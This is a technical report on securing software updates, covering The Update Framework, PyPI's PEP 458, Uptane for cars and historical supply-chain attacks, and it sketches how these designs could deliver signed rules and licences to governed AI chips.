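Two break-ins around August 2008 had exposed the problem. An intruder got into the server where the Linux distribution Fedora signed its packages. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. At Red Hat, another Linux vendor, special hardware seems to have kept the key safe, but the intruder still got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, signed with it. Red Hat had no secure way to make customers' machines reject them. Samuel and colleagues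 therefore treat being able to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

They define the risk of a key as

risk = probability of theft × harm the thief could do.

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a key will be stolen or the damage a thief could do with it, but the product of the two still guides the design. Keys on internet-facing servers are easy to steal, so they should have little power, while powerful keys should be kept on machines with no network connection and rarely used.

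### The attacks on TUF's list

An updater must verify that the files it installs are genuine, current, and belong together. The specification of The Update Framework lists the ways an attacker can interfere with this. The simplest is arbitrary installation, in which the attacker answers an update request with their own file. Rollback and freeze attacks use genuine but outdated files. In a mix-and-match attack, the device receives genuine files that were never current together, such as this month's program with last year's faulty library.

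An endless data attack sends a file so large that it fills the disk. In a fast-forward attack, someone who briefly holds a key publishes a false version 2,000,000,000, so devices later reject the genuine version 813 as out of date. The list also covers unwanted extra software, the wrong software, mirrors (servers that hold copies of the files) that block updates, and the theft of fewer keys than a role requires.

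Protection here means that the attack fails, but the device may still not get its update. Anyone who controls its connection can block the files, and the updater can only detect that something is wrong. Mathewson (2009) accepted the same limit for Thandy, the Tor anonymity network's updater and the system from which TUF developed, writing that an attacker could at worst deny updates in a way that users could detect.

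### Four roles with separate keys

TUF divides signing among four roles. They sign only the update metadata, not the updates themselves, so TUF can deliver a settings file as easily as a program.

| Role | What it signs | How often | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and the required number of signatures for every role, including root | When keys change or the file is about to expire | Offline, with several people |
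| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file that devices may install | With each release | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | With each release | Offline if possible, but some projects automate it |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | Automatically, for example every day | Online |

Each role can require signatures from k of its n keys. Samuel and colleagues recommend this for root and targets, and consider one key enough for the other two roles. They warn small organisations against creating more keys than they can store separately, because ten keys on one laptop are as easy to steal as one.

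### How a device checks an update

The updater first notes the time and uses it for every expiry check, so that a file cannot expire halfway through the process.

It then updates its root file. The vendor ships the first copy with the updater, which gives the device its root of trust. Suppose the device holds version 4. It asks for version 5 and accepts it only if

#{i in R_4 : i signed version 5} ≥ t_4 and #{i in R_5 : i signed version 5} ≥ t_5,

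where R_N is the set of root keys that version N lists and t_N is the number of signatures it requires. The first condition shows that the old keyholders agreed to the change, and the second that enough of the new ones hold working keys. The updater repeats this for version 6 and so on until the server has nothing newer. A device that spent years in a drawer can therefore follow several changes of key. The versions in between may have expired, but the last one must still be valid.

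If the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, the updater deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files. This undoes a fast-forward attack, because the updater no longer compares genuine version numbers with the thief's inflated one.

Next the updater downloads the timestamp file. It has no signed record of this file's size, so it stops downloading at a preset limit. *Tool release metadata v1*, the open-source project Morphir's rules for its own releases, sets the limit at 64 KiB. The updater then checks the signatures and expiry date, and confirms that the version number is not lower than the last one it accepted. If the number is the same, nothing has changed and the process ends.

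The updater downloads the snapshot file and compares its hash and version number with those in the timestamp file. It checks the signatures and the expiry date, and confirms that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to an earlier version. The targets file must then match the snapshot file, carry enough valid signatures, and not have expired. The updater downloads the update only after these checks pass. It accepts no more bytes than the targets file lists, checks the hash, and hands the file over for installation.

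The rollback checks rely on the updater's record of earlier versions. A newly reset device has no such record, so an attacker could give it old metadata that had not yet expired. The freeze checks rely on the device's clock, and Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the clock may be able to hide a freeze.

### What a thief gains from each key

The table below follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues, who call the snapshot role "release". It assumes that the attacker controls what the device receives and has stolen enough keys to sign for the role. The last column adds example expiry times of one day for the timestamp file, one week for snapshot, three months for targets and one year for root.

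| Keys stolen | Can install malicious files? | Can mix old and new files? | Longest undetected freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | One day |
| Snapshot, targets, or both | No | No | One day |
| Timestamp | No | No | One week |
| Timestamp and targets | No | No | One week |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Yes | Three months |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes | One year |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Unlimited |

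A thief with the timestamp key can keep signing statements that an old snapshot file is current, but cannot extend the snapshot file's expiry date. Each further key the thief steals removes another limit. Shorter expiry times would shorten the longest possible freeze, but keyholders would have to bring their offline keys out more often, giving thieves more chances to steal them.

Stolen targets keys are often more dangerous than the table suggests. Many vendors would keep the timestamp and snapshot keys on one server, and an intruder who broke into it would also need only the targets keys to install malicious files.

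In the 2010 design, the snapshot file also listed the hash of each targets file. The current specification makes that hash optional and requires only the version number. Without the hash, someone who had the targets keys and controlled the connection could replace the targets file with a false one with the same version number. A device that did not already have the genuine file would not detect the change. Vendors who want the protection in the table should include the hash.

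The root keyholders can replace any other role's stolen keys by signing a new root file. An attacker who controls a device's connection can withhold that file without a root key, but only until the device's current root file expires. With a one-year expiry, a device could keep trusting stolen keys for up to a year after the vendor replaced them.

If a thief has enough root keys, the device cannot tell the thief's messages from the vendor's. The vendor then has to deliver new root keys by another route, such as a fresh installer. The specification recommends assuming that the thief has already taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

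### Delegating part of the targets role

The targets role can delegate some of its authority to other keys. Suppose a company makes phones and routers. Its targets file could list the router team's public keys, the number of signatures required, and the file names the team may approve, such as everything under "router/". The router team then signs its own targets file and can delegate in turn. Someone who steals the team's keys still cannot approve phone software. The company can withdraw the team's authority by signing a new targets file without that entry.

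Two teams may have authority over the same file. The updater searches the delegations in the order the targets file lists them and uses the first match. A delegation can also be "terminating", meaning the search ends there even if the team has not listed the file. A public package collection could use this to make a developer the only source of their own package. Someone who stole the key on the collection's server could not then supply a false version, because the updater would stop searching before reaching it.

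These rules work only if programmers implement them correctly. releasealert.dev's *theupdateframework/tuf-conformance* records a fault in a TUF program written in Go. The program could follow delegations in the wrong order, so a less trusted role could have answered before a more trusted one. The developers fixed the fault in version 2.0.1.

### Thirteen years of plans for the Python package index

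PyPI, the Python package collection, has made the longest attempt to adopt TUF. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed that PyPI sign metadata for every package. Developers upload at all hours and expect immediate publication, so PyPI would have to sign automatically with an online key. The root keys would stay offline. PyPI would destroy the targets keys after using them to sign one file that rarely changes. If that file needed changing, the root keyholders could appoint new targets keys.

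The size of the metadata was an early obstacle. In August 2013, a single list of about 220,000 files was 42 megabytes. The plan therefore divides the files into thousands of bins by the hash of each file's name, and an updater downloads only the bins it needs. In a test, this cut the metadata for one installation to between 1.3 and 111 kilobytes. By November 2019, PyPI had about 2.27 million files. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommended 16,384 bins and estimated that the metadata would add 5% to 9% to the average download for returning users and 69% for new ones.

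The proposal would protect users from hijacked mirrors and delivery networks, but not from an intruder in PyPI itself, who could use the online key to sign anything. The offline root keys would only help PyPI recover afterwards. From 2014 to 2018, Python's developers discussed a second proposal, which would close this gap by having package maintainers sign with their own keys. They postponed it until the first proposal was approved.

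That approval came in 2020, after work on the first proposal had paused in 2019 for lack of money. In 2022, de Araujo, Pühringer and Lock reported in *PEP 458 current status and next steps* that they had written the code but PyPI's maintainers had not formally reviewed it. They sympathised with the maintainers, because the changes were complex and the proposal ran to about 39 printed pages. VMware's *Implementing PEP 458 to Secure PyPI Downloads* (2022), a developer's account, also describes the first submission as too big to review easily.

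The developers then moved most of the work into a separate service, RSTUF, which a package collection can run alongside its existing software. *It's happening* (EuroPython, 2024), which announced a conference talk about RSTUF, acknowledged that the proposal was still not in production after a decade. RSTUF had its first stable release in August 2025 (de Araujo, *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release*, 2025).

For PyPI itself, *Roadmap for PEP 458* (di, 2022) listed 52 tasks, of which 38 were complete in May 2025. At that time, the request to add the matching checks to pip, the program that installs Python packages, was still labeled "blocked". In February 2026 the proposal's official status was still "Accepted", not "Final", which Python uses for standards it has finished implementing.

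### Sigstore, containers and cloud companies

PyPI introduced a different defence first, announcing support for signed provenance in November 2024 (PyPI, 2024). The signing uses Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to a login identity instead of a long-lived key. Anyone checking a Sigstore signature needs Sigstore's public keys, which normally arrive through TUF, so some Python users already depend on TUF indirectly.

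Companies can also run a private copy of Sigstore with their own TUF files. Petrov (2026) compared several tools for doing this and found the most secure approach excessive for a company's internal use. A simpler server, however, generated new root keys each time it restarted. Updaters that trusted the previous keys would have no signed path to the new ones, which defeats the purpose of the root role.

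Docker, whose software packages programs into "containers" that run on any server, built its image-signing service Notary on TUF. Both projects joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in October 2017, according to The Update Framework. Docker began retiring Notary signatures for its official images in 2025. TUF's developers listed Cloudflare, Datadog, DigitalOcean, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and VMware among the companies using the design in production, but the list is old and some may have stopped.

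Kuppusamy and colleagues count three independent security audits of the TUF specification. The security firm X41 D-Sec (2022) examined the main Python version of TUF, including the steps that a device follows, but not the separate packages it depends on. The same firm spent 22 person-days on RSTUF in early 2025, according to OSTIF, which organises audits of open-source software. OpenSSF's *Repository Service for The Update Framework (RSTUF) Reaches New Security Milestone* (2025) reports a range of findings, none critical.

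### What TUF leaves to others

TUF does not secure the first installation. A user who downloads a false installer also gets the attacker's root keys, so the attacker's updates will pass every later check. TUF also leaves the response to a failed check up to each updater. TUF can report a possible freeze attack, but the vendor must choose whether the device keeps running, stops, or alerts someone.

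TUF verifies that the authorised keyholders approved a particular file and that the file is current, but not that the file is harmless. Samuel and colleagues assumed that the vendor's internal processes were secure and left them out of scope. The altered version of SolarWinds' Orion would have passed every TUF check, because SolarWinds itself signed it.

PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes similar cases from that year. Attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, through the projects' use of Trivy, a security scanner. The projects' automated build process referred to Trivy by a label that someone could move to different code. PyPI accepted the harmful versions as the projects' own releases, and under the first TUF proposal its online key would have signed them like any other upload.

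A member of Python's security response team had raised this objection in the public discussion of *PEP 458*. As far as they knew, nobody had ever corrupted PyPI's files in a way that TUF would detect, while people uploaded malicious packages with legitimate metadata every day. This was a reasonable argument for PyPI to work on other defences first, though an intruder who did corrupt its files could reach every Python user at once. The argument is weaker for an update channel with only a few authorised signers. Strangers cannot publish there, so stolen keys and hijacked servers account for more of the danger.

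## Uptane and its adaptation to AI chips

Uptane adapts The Update Framework (TUF) to cars. A public package collection gives all its users the same files, but a carmaker has to send different files to different cars. A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run the engine, brakes, door locks and so on. The software for these units comes from several suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different versions because one owner has paid for extra features. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues (2016) presented the original design in *Uptane*, having developed it with the main companies in the American car industry.

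Governed AI chips would raise similar problems. Each chip may need its own licence, some would be at sites with no outside connection, and all would have to keep accepting valid updates for years.

### Two repositories that must agree

Uptane splits signing between two repositories, each with its own set of TUF's four roles. The image repository holds every approved software image and signed metadata about it. People run this repository and rarely change it, so its keys can stay offline. The carmaker can also delegate signing, for example by letting the brake unit's manufacturer sign that unit's images. The director repository specifies which approved images a particular car should install. It responds to cars automatically, so its keys have to be online.

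Suppose a supplier signs new brake software and the carmaker adds it to the image repository. When a car next checks for updates, it sends the director a list of its installed software, in which each unit has signed its own entry. The director looks up the car in a private database, checks the signatures, and works out which images are compatible. It then signs instructions for that car alone, listing each unit's serial number and the name and hash of the image that unit should install.

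Uptane released version 2.1.0 of its standard in June 2023. Under Uptane's rules for full verification, unit u installs image m only if

D_u(m) = I(m), H(m) = h, and r(m) ≥ r_0.

D_u(m) is the entry for m in the director's instructions to that unit, and I(m) is the image repository's entry for the same file. Both entries contain the file's size and hash h. The release counter r(m) goes up with each new version, and r_0 is the counter of the installed version. The standard recommends this counter but does not require it.

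An intruder who steals the director's keys can therefore send a car only images that the offline keyholders have approved, and the counter rules out old ones. The intruder could still choose new images that do not work together, which might make the car fail. Someone who stole only the image repository's keys could approve malicious software but could not tell any car to install it. The carmaker can also quickly withdraw a faulty image by changing the director's instructions, without fetching the offline keys.

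Uptane's threat model assumes that an attacker may take over one of its two repositories, along with the keys stored there, but not both repositories. This is reasonable only if different people run the repositories on different systems.

### Units that check less

One unit, the primary, downloads files for the whole car and passes them on to the others, the secondaries. The primary must perform full verification, which means checking all four kinds of metadata from the director, then all four from the image repository, and then comparing the two. Secondaries should repeat these checks in case an attacker has taken over the primary. But some controllers are slow or have little memory, as Uptane's *Best Practices* explains, and these may use partial verification, which checks only the director's targets file, which lists the images to install.

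Partial verification gives up the protection of the image repository. Kuppusamy and colleagues found that an attacker who had stolen the director's keys and taken over a car's primary unit could install any software on units that used partial verification. They recommended full verification for every unit that affects safety.

In 2024 Lorch, Larraz and colleagues published *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, which showed that the thief does not need the primary, only access to the car's internal network. They translated the standard into a formal model and used software to search it for attacks on units with partial verification, testing eight security properties against nine kinds of attacker. The search found five known weaknesses and six new ones. It found no attack in 20 combinations of property and attacker, but it proved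 that none existed in only 14 of them and ran out of time on the other six. An earlier analysis of version 2.0, *Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard* (Boureanu, 2024), had the same problem. According to Lorch and colleagues, some of its proofs took more than 20 hours on powerful servers or never finished.

One of the new weaknesses comes from optional features. If a carmaker leaves out release counters and does not raise the version number each time it changes a metadata file, an attacker can carry out a rollback attack without stealing any key. Lorch and colleagues also found that the Uptane software in Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that several large carmakers use, omitted parts of the metadata checks. Uptane's maintainers confirmed the findings and have fixed some of the weaknesses.

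### Telling the time

An expiry date protects a device only if the device has the correct date, and most control units have no reliable clock. In the 2016 design, each unit sends a random number through the primary to a time server, which signs the number together with the current time. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply. Version 2.0.0 of the standard, released in 2022, dropped this server and left carmakers to choose their own secure source of time, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Uptane releases new version of its Standard*.

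Lorch and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this part of the design without stolen keys. If the attacker blocks the time messages, the unit's clock stays at the last time it verified, so old instructions never seem to expire. This allows a freeze attack. The standard did not specify whether a unit should abandon an update when it has no fresh time, and Uptane's deployment advice instructed units in one passage to continue and in another to stop.

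### A sketch for governed chips

The adaptation below is an original sketch, not a published proposal. It combines Uptane with the flexHEG design and cites sources for borrowed ideas.

| Part of Uptane | In a car | On a governed chip | Signing keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image repository | Carmaker and suppliers approve software | Several governments approve rules, and the manufacturer co-signs firmware | Offline, each with its own signer |
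| Director repository | Carmaker's server picks images for each car | Licensing service assigns approved rules and issues licences | Online, in a device that limits how much it signs |
| Primary | Connected control unit | The owner's update server | None that the chips trust |
| Secondary | Brake or door unit | Guarantee processor | Its own attestation key, sealed inside |
| List of installed software | Signed by each unit | Attestation reports | The chip's attestation key |
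| Time source | Carmaker's choice | Time service, plus a clock inside the enclosure | Online, used only for time |

Aarne and Petrie expect that states would eventually need an international body to standardise the flexHEG design, oversee production, and keep a registry of relevant chips. That body could host the image repository without holding any of the keys that approve rules, and flexHEG's requirement for k of n signatures would apply. Uptane also lets a repository require several roles to sign the same metadata, so firmware could need signatures from both the manufacturer and the governments, while a change to a training limit could need only the governments' signatures.

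Deciding who should run the director is harder. If one government ran it for everyone, that government could choose which approved rules applied to its rivals' chips. If each country ran a director for its own chips, it could assign itself the most lenient approved rules. The offline signers would have to limit this by removing old rules promptly and setting a minimum version. The Uptane standard allows more than two repositories, so a chip could also require the directors of two rival governments to agree, but then either government could block the chip's updates.

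A director would suit the fast policy channel that Dalrymple proposed, because within minutes it could activate an emergency rule that governments had signed in advance. A thief with the director's keys could activate any of these signed rules but could not write new ones. If the rules included an emergency halt to all training, the thief could stop every large training run at once.

Licences would get less protection than rules because officials could not sign one for every chip with offline keys. The director would have to issue them alone, with no matching entry in the image repository, so anyone who stole its keys could issue or refuse licences at will. The offline signers could limit the damage by approving a rule that caps the length of any licence, and the root keyholders could replace the stolen keys. A reply that contains no new files would also need to name the chip. NYU Secure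 Systems Lab's *Uptane V.2.0.0* (2022) lists a similar requirement among that version's changes to the Uptane standard. Without it, an attacker could record the reply to one car and replay it to another.

### Replacing the car's primary

Uptane's threat model excludes an attacker who controls both the primary and a secondary in the same car. In a data centre, the chips' owner is the person most likely to attack the server that acts as the primary. The owner controls that server, the network and the building, and has physical possession of the chips.

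The update server should therefore only store and pass on files, and every guarantee processor should fully verify them itself. This seems feasible, since the guarantee processor already has to check signatures. If the network card or management controller took that role, as Petrie and Aarne consider, it could also fetch files for the chips in its server, but each chip's own processor would still have to repeat the checks, as a car's secondaries should.

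The small security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch could do only something like partial verification, because they have no second source to compare a licence with. That is tolerable for a licence that only starts or stops the chip, but would be dangerous for new firmware.

### Sites without a connection

The Uptane standard allows for cars that cannot download an update, and describes a carmaker sending USB drives to owners and dealers. A courier could similarly bring both repositories' files to an isolated data centre. If each chip's metadata and licence took up 20 kilobytes, the files for 100,000 chips would total 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

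The files' expiry dates would cause more trouble than their size. If the timestamp file expired after one day, a courier would have to come every day, but if it expired after 30 days, an owner could ignore a new rule for a month. A one-way data link could avoid this tradeoff by delivering new files daily. But attestation reports could not leave through it, so the director would have to prepare each chip's files from its own records, and inspectors would have to collect the reports.

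A one-way link would also prevent the guarantee processor from sending the random number used in Uptane's original time protocol, so the processor would need a battery-powered clock inside the enclosure. Signed dates could move this clock forward but never back. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their design goals. Ordinary drift would not matter much, because a clock that drifted by 20 parts per million would be off by about ten minutes after a year.

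Loss of power to the clock would be more serious, because an owner could cut the power deliberately and then supply old files that seemed current. The safest rule would be for the chip to stop working until a courier had taken out a random number and brought back a signed reply.

### How many signatures to require

Each signature added to the approval rule makes an update harder to forge but easier to block. As an illustration, suppose there are n signers, an attacker compromises each of them with probability p, and the compromises are independent. The chance that the attacker controls at least j signers is

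Q(j) = sum over i from j to n of C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. Forging an update takes k signers, so its probability is Q(k). Blocking one takes n − k + 1 signers who refuse to sign, so its probability is Q(n − k + 1).

The table uses five signers and p = 5%. The last two columns add a 2% chance that a single failure, such as a flaw in shared signing software, compromises all five signers at once. These percentages are assumptions, not estimates of how often governments lose their keys.

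| Signatures required | Forging | Blocking | Forging, with common failure | Blocking, with common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 2.0% | 24% |

If signers are independent, requiring four signatures instead of three makes forgery about 39 times less likely but blocking about 20 times more likely. A failure common to the signers removes almost all of the protection gained against forgery, while blocking remains more likely. Five signers who share a supplier, a review tool or a build server may therefore be little safer than three, and it would be better to make the existing signers more independent than to require another signature. The blocking figures cover only attackers, not governments that refuse to sign for their own reasons.

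A director with separate staff and software helps protect against a failure shared by the signers, because forging a rule then requires compromising both the signers and the director. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of compromising the director, since its keys are online. Under the three-of-five rule, the chance of forgery falls from 2.1% to about 0.4%, provided that the director doesn't share the signers' weakness. But an intruder in the director can withhold every update and licence, so the chance of a blockage rises to at least 20%. Spare licences would reduce that harm. A second director with the same powers would too, but either director could then activate any rule on the list.

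Shared hardware could be another common point of failure. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that the device lock if the processors' outputs differ. They think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Like Petrie and Aarne's arrangement of three processors, this design would not stop a malicious file with enough valid signatures.

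### The historical cases against these defences

In *Securing Over-the-Air Updates Against Nation State Actors* (2017), Justin Cappos, who helped design both TUF and Uptane, used Flame and NotPetya as examples of the danger from software updaters. No single defence would have stopped all the attacks on ordinary software.

The table shows whether each attack, as carried out, would have succeeded against each defence. "Limited" means that the defence would have stopped only part of the attack, or that the answer depends on facts investigators have not established. The signature check accepts any file whose signature traces back to the vendor. The signers keep their keys off the vendor's servers. They rebuild the software only in the last column, where the customer's machine also refuses any file that independent parties have not reproduced from the source code.

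| Case | Signature check on the device | k-of-n approval | TUF or Uptane roles | Independent rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Not stopped: Windows accepted the forged certificate | Stopped: the licensing key would not be a listed signer | Stopped: the root file would not list the licensing key | Stopped: nobody could reproduce the fake patch |
| M.E.Doc | Limited: blocks files altered on the server, not in the build | Limited: signers might approve an altered build | Limited: offline keys block only files altered on the server | Limited: misses a backdoor in the source code |
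| CCleaner | Not stopped: Piriform signed the altered build | Not stopped: signers would approve the same build | Not stopped: the offline keys would sign it too | Stopped: a clean build would differ |
| ASUS Live Update | Not stopped: the files had genuine ASUS signatures | Stopped: the attackers would need signers outside ASUS | Limited: depends on how well ASUS protected the targets keys | Stopped: the altered 2015 file matches no build |
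| SolarWinds Orion | Not stopped: SolarWinds signed the altered build | Not stopped: signers would approve the same build | Not stopped: the metadata would list the altered file | Stopped: a clean build would lack the backdoor |
| Notepad++ | Stopped: the attackers had no signing key | Stopped: the attackers had no signing keys | Stopped: the updater would reject the false address | Stopped: the false installer matches no build |
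| AOMEI Backupper | Limited: blocks the archive, not the theft of password hashes | Limited: same gap unless signers also approve the instructions | Stopped, if the signed metadata covers the pop-up instructions | Limited: the theft of password hashes used no program |
| cPGuard | Stopped, if the signing key was not on the copied servers | Stopped: one company's servers would not hold enough keys | Stopped: the upload key could not sign metadata | Stopped: the fake script matches no build |

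Only independent rebuilding would have stopped the attacks on CCleaner and SolarWinds, because the vendors themselves approved the altered files. The Uptane project has cited SolarWinds as a reminder that every update carries risk, but its standard leaves compromised build systems out of scope and recommends combining Uptane with tools such as in-toto. The Uptane community has approved an extension, Scudo, that could become part of the official deployment advice.

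The attack on Viasat's modems fits none of the columns, because the attackers used management commands that no update check covered. The marks favour the defences, because they assume that attackers would not have adapted. If independent rebuilds had been in place, the SolarWinds intruders might have tried to hide the backdoor in Orion's source code, as the XZ Utils developer later did with his. None of these vendors required signatures from several organisations, so the attacks don't show how well k-of-n approval withstands a determined attacker.

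## Detecting a malicious update and recovering from it

If an attacker gets a malicious update past all these defences, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices it and whether anyone can still repair the devices that installed it.

### How long the hijacks lasted

Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026) reports that from 8 April 2026 the official website of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for opening disk images, offered installers that contained a backdoor and carried the developer's signature. Kaspersky recorded several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries but saw further malware on only about a dozen machines.

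The table measures the time from the first known malicious file until somebody discovered the attack or it ended.

| Case | Duration | Who found it | Valid vendor signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | About two years | Outside researchers | Forged |
| SolarWinds Orion | Almost nine months | A customer, the security firm FireEye | Yes |
| ASUS Live Update | Seven months | Outside researchers | Yes |
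| Notepad++ | Up to six months | Outside researchers | Not needed |
| AOMEI Backupper | April to July 2026, in short bursts | An outside security firm and its customer | Not needed |
| M.E.Doc | Ten weeks | Outside researchers, after NotPetya had struck | Unknown |
| CCleaner | Four weeks | Outside researchers | Yes |
| DAEMON Tools | About four weeks | Outside researchers | Yes |
| eScan | Two hours | Vendor and an outside firm both claim it | Disputed |
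| cPGuard | Just over 70 minutes | Unclear | Not needed |

Six of the ten attacks lasted ten weeks or more. eScan is the only vendor in the table that claims to have discovered the attack on its own updates, and the security firm Morphisec says it detected that attack within hours. Vendors often had little to find. ASUS's archive contained only clean files, and AOMEI's servers held the correct files almost all the time. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed episodes of ten, six and five minutes.

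Most of the discoveries came from people who could see what programs were doing on customers' machines or networks. Such monitoring would be harder with a guarantee processor, because the owner cannot install security software inside a sealed enclosure.

The table probably understates how long hijacks last, since it leaves out undiscovered ones. An investigation can also miss the earlier part of an attack. T21's *El parche confiable que abrió la puerta al espionaje* (2026) reports that the Notepad++ attackers changed their servers, files and methods in each phase, and that the first public reports covered only the last phase. An organisation that searched its computers for the published traces could have missed an earlier infection.

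### Putting every signed item on a public record

A transparency log is a public list of signed items that nobody can edit without being detected. If devices accept only items on the list, an attacker who has stolen the signing keys can still sign a malicious file but cannot use it in secret.

The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries, it hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two values into a single root, R. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. The device repeats the last steps and checks that it gets R. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof. A million chips with 90-day licences would need about four million licences a year, so a proof would contain 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes. A courier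 could carry the proofs to an isolated site along with the licences.

The log mainly helps signers by letting them compare it with their own records. The ASUS attackers signed their files outside the company's normal process, so ASUS would have seen entries it could not match to any release. AOMEI's attackers restored the original files within minutes, but a log entry would have remained. A governed chip could also refuse any extension of old rules that was not in the log, which would expose a state that secretly signed one for its own data centres.

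A log could also help to show that nobody has issued a licence for a particular chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state might want to prove this so that others know the chip cannot be running. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a signer has not approved an update would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signing key. If chips accepted only logged licences, other states could search the log instead. But each entry would have to identify its chip, so outsiders could also count the running chips.

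### False copies of the log

A log's operator could show one version to the public and another to a chosen victim. *Contour* (2017), a proposal prompted partly by Flame, points out that an attacker who controls the victim's connection can stop the victim from comparing versions with anyone else. The malicious update can also contain code that turns off the comparison. Contour would therefore anchor the log in the Bitcoin blockchain, which is hard to rewrite and is stored on many independent computers.

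Another remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the root. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a system in which a thief with an authority's keys cannot produce an acceptable statement without also showing it to many witnesses. A guarantee processor that used witnesses would install file m only if it had k valid signatures and

Path(H(m), π) = R and #{j in W : j signed R} ≥ w,

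where π is the list of hashes in the proof, Path recomputes the root from them, W is the set of witnesses and w is the number required. The witnesses need to confirm only that each new version of the log extends the previous one, so they do not have to understand chips. Organisations that distrust the signers could do this work.

### Logs in use

Sigstore records signatures in a public log called Rekor. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore users, found that eight participants used Rekor but that participants said very little about witnessing or monitoring. The researchers consider this notable because a log depends on such checks to reveal misconduct by its operator. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) proposes a stricter system for cloud software that refuses any item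 without proof that it has been logged. That system still assumes that enough outsiders are watching the log.

Google keeps a public log of the factory software for its newer Pixel phones. Owners can use a computer to compare their phone's software with the log, but few are likely to do so, and the phone can install an update that is not in the log.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on remote servers, comes closer to what a governed chip would need. A device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software in Apple's log. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that Apple does not make its builds reproducible, so outsiders can inspect the finished files but have limited ways to tie them to particular source code. In some circumstances, Apple may publish a file up to 90 days late. After that delay, a policy update valid for three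 months could expire before outsiders had examined it.

A log of hashes alone would also show that a new rule existed without showing what it did. The signers would therefore have to publish the policy files too, or at least give them to every party bound by the rules. Even then, a log would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor without an independent rebuild, because the altered version of Orion would have been logged as a normal release.

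### What attestation would have reported

Attestation also fails to detect a malicious update that the vendor has signed and published. A device reports the hash of the code it is running, and a verifier looks for that hash on the vendor's list of releases. If a SolarWinds customer had asked for such a report in April 2020, it would have been accurate, and the hash would have matched the list even though the network was open to the intruders, because SolarWinds had signed and published the version with the backdoor.

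The same applies to the DAEMON Tools installers and the altered CCleaner. The eScan case is less clear because Kaspersky considered the signature fake, but Morphisec said the attackers used a compromised eScan certificate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *eScan Antivirus Supply Chain Breach Delivers Signed Malware* (2026). If Morphisec is right, checking the signature would not have helped.

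Attestation is more useful when the code differs from every known release, or when an owner secretly keeps an old version. Petrie also wants the attestation report to include the anti-rollback counter, to prove that a chip can no longer return to firmware that lacks the licence check.

Attestation becomes useful again once researchers have identified a malicious version, because it shows which chips are running it. AOMEI could not identify its infected customers three months after the last known episode. A chip authority with recent attestation reports could search them for the malicious version's hash, as long as the hardware that produced the reports did not depend on the malicious firmware.

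### Staged release and malware that waits

A vendor can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few machines first. Suppose an authority governs 100,000 chips and sends a new version to 1% of them for a day, then to 10% for two days, then to the rest. An update that immediately stopped every chip it reached would stop 1,000 chips instead of 100,000. The same 1% stage would have cut the CrowdStrike failure from about 8.5 million machines to about 85,000.

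Rarer faults are harder to catch. The two stages amount to 1,000 chips for one day and 10,000 for two, or 21,000 chip-days. If a fault has probability q of appearing on a given chip each day, the chance that it appears at least once during the trial is

1 − (1 − q)^21,000.

This is practically certain if q is one in a thousand, but only about 19% if q is one in 100,000.

An attacker can also design an update to behave normally during the trial. SolarWinds' SUNBURST backdoor did nothing for 12 to 14 days. Under this schedule, every chip would have the update by the end of day 3, and the backdoor would activate on day 12 at the earliest. A 15-day trial would have caught it only if somebody recognised what it did once active, and the attackers could have defeated that trial by extending the delay to a month. Testers could set a laboratory chip's clock ahead to skip the delay, but SUNBURST also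 checked whether it was on an organisation's network before it acted.

Selective targeting also makes the trial less likely to catch malicious firmware. If the firmware acts on only ten of the 100,000 chips, a random 1% of the chips has a 90% chance of including none of the ten, and a random 10% has a 35% chance.

Staging delays emergency changes because most chips keep the old rules during the trial. The delay may matter little for a training limit. In three days, the 16,000-chip training run in the earlier example would use only about 2% of a 10^26-operation limit. The delay would matter much more if governments were trying to stop a dangerous model that was already running.

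Signers could exempt an emergency rule from the staged rollout if they had already tested and logged it, but a hijacker would then try to pass off a malicious update as an emergency. The chips themselves would have to enforce the distinction, for example by accepting only changes to numerical values through the fast route. The authority would also have to choose at random which chips receive updates first, since no government would want its own data centres to be the regular test site.

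### When the counter shuts out the repair

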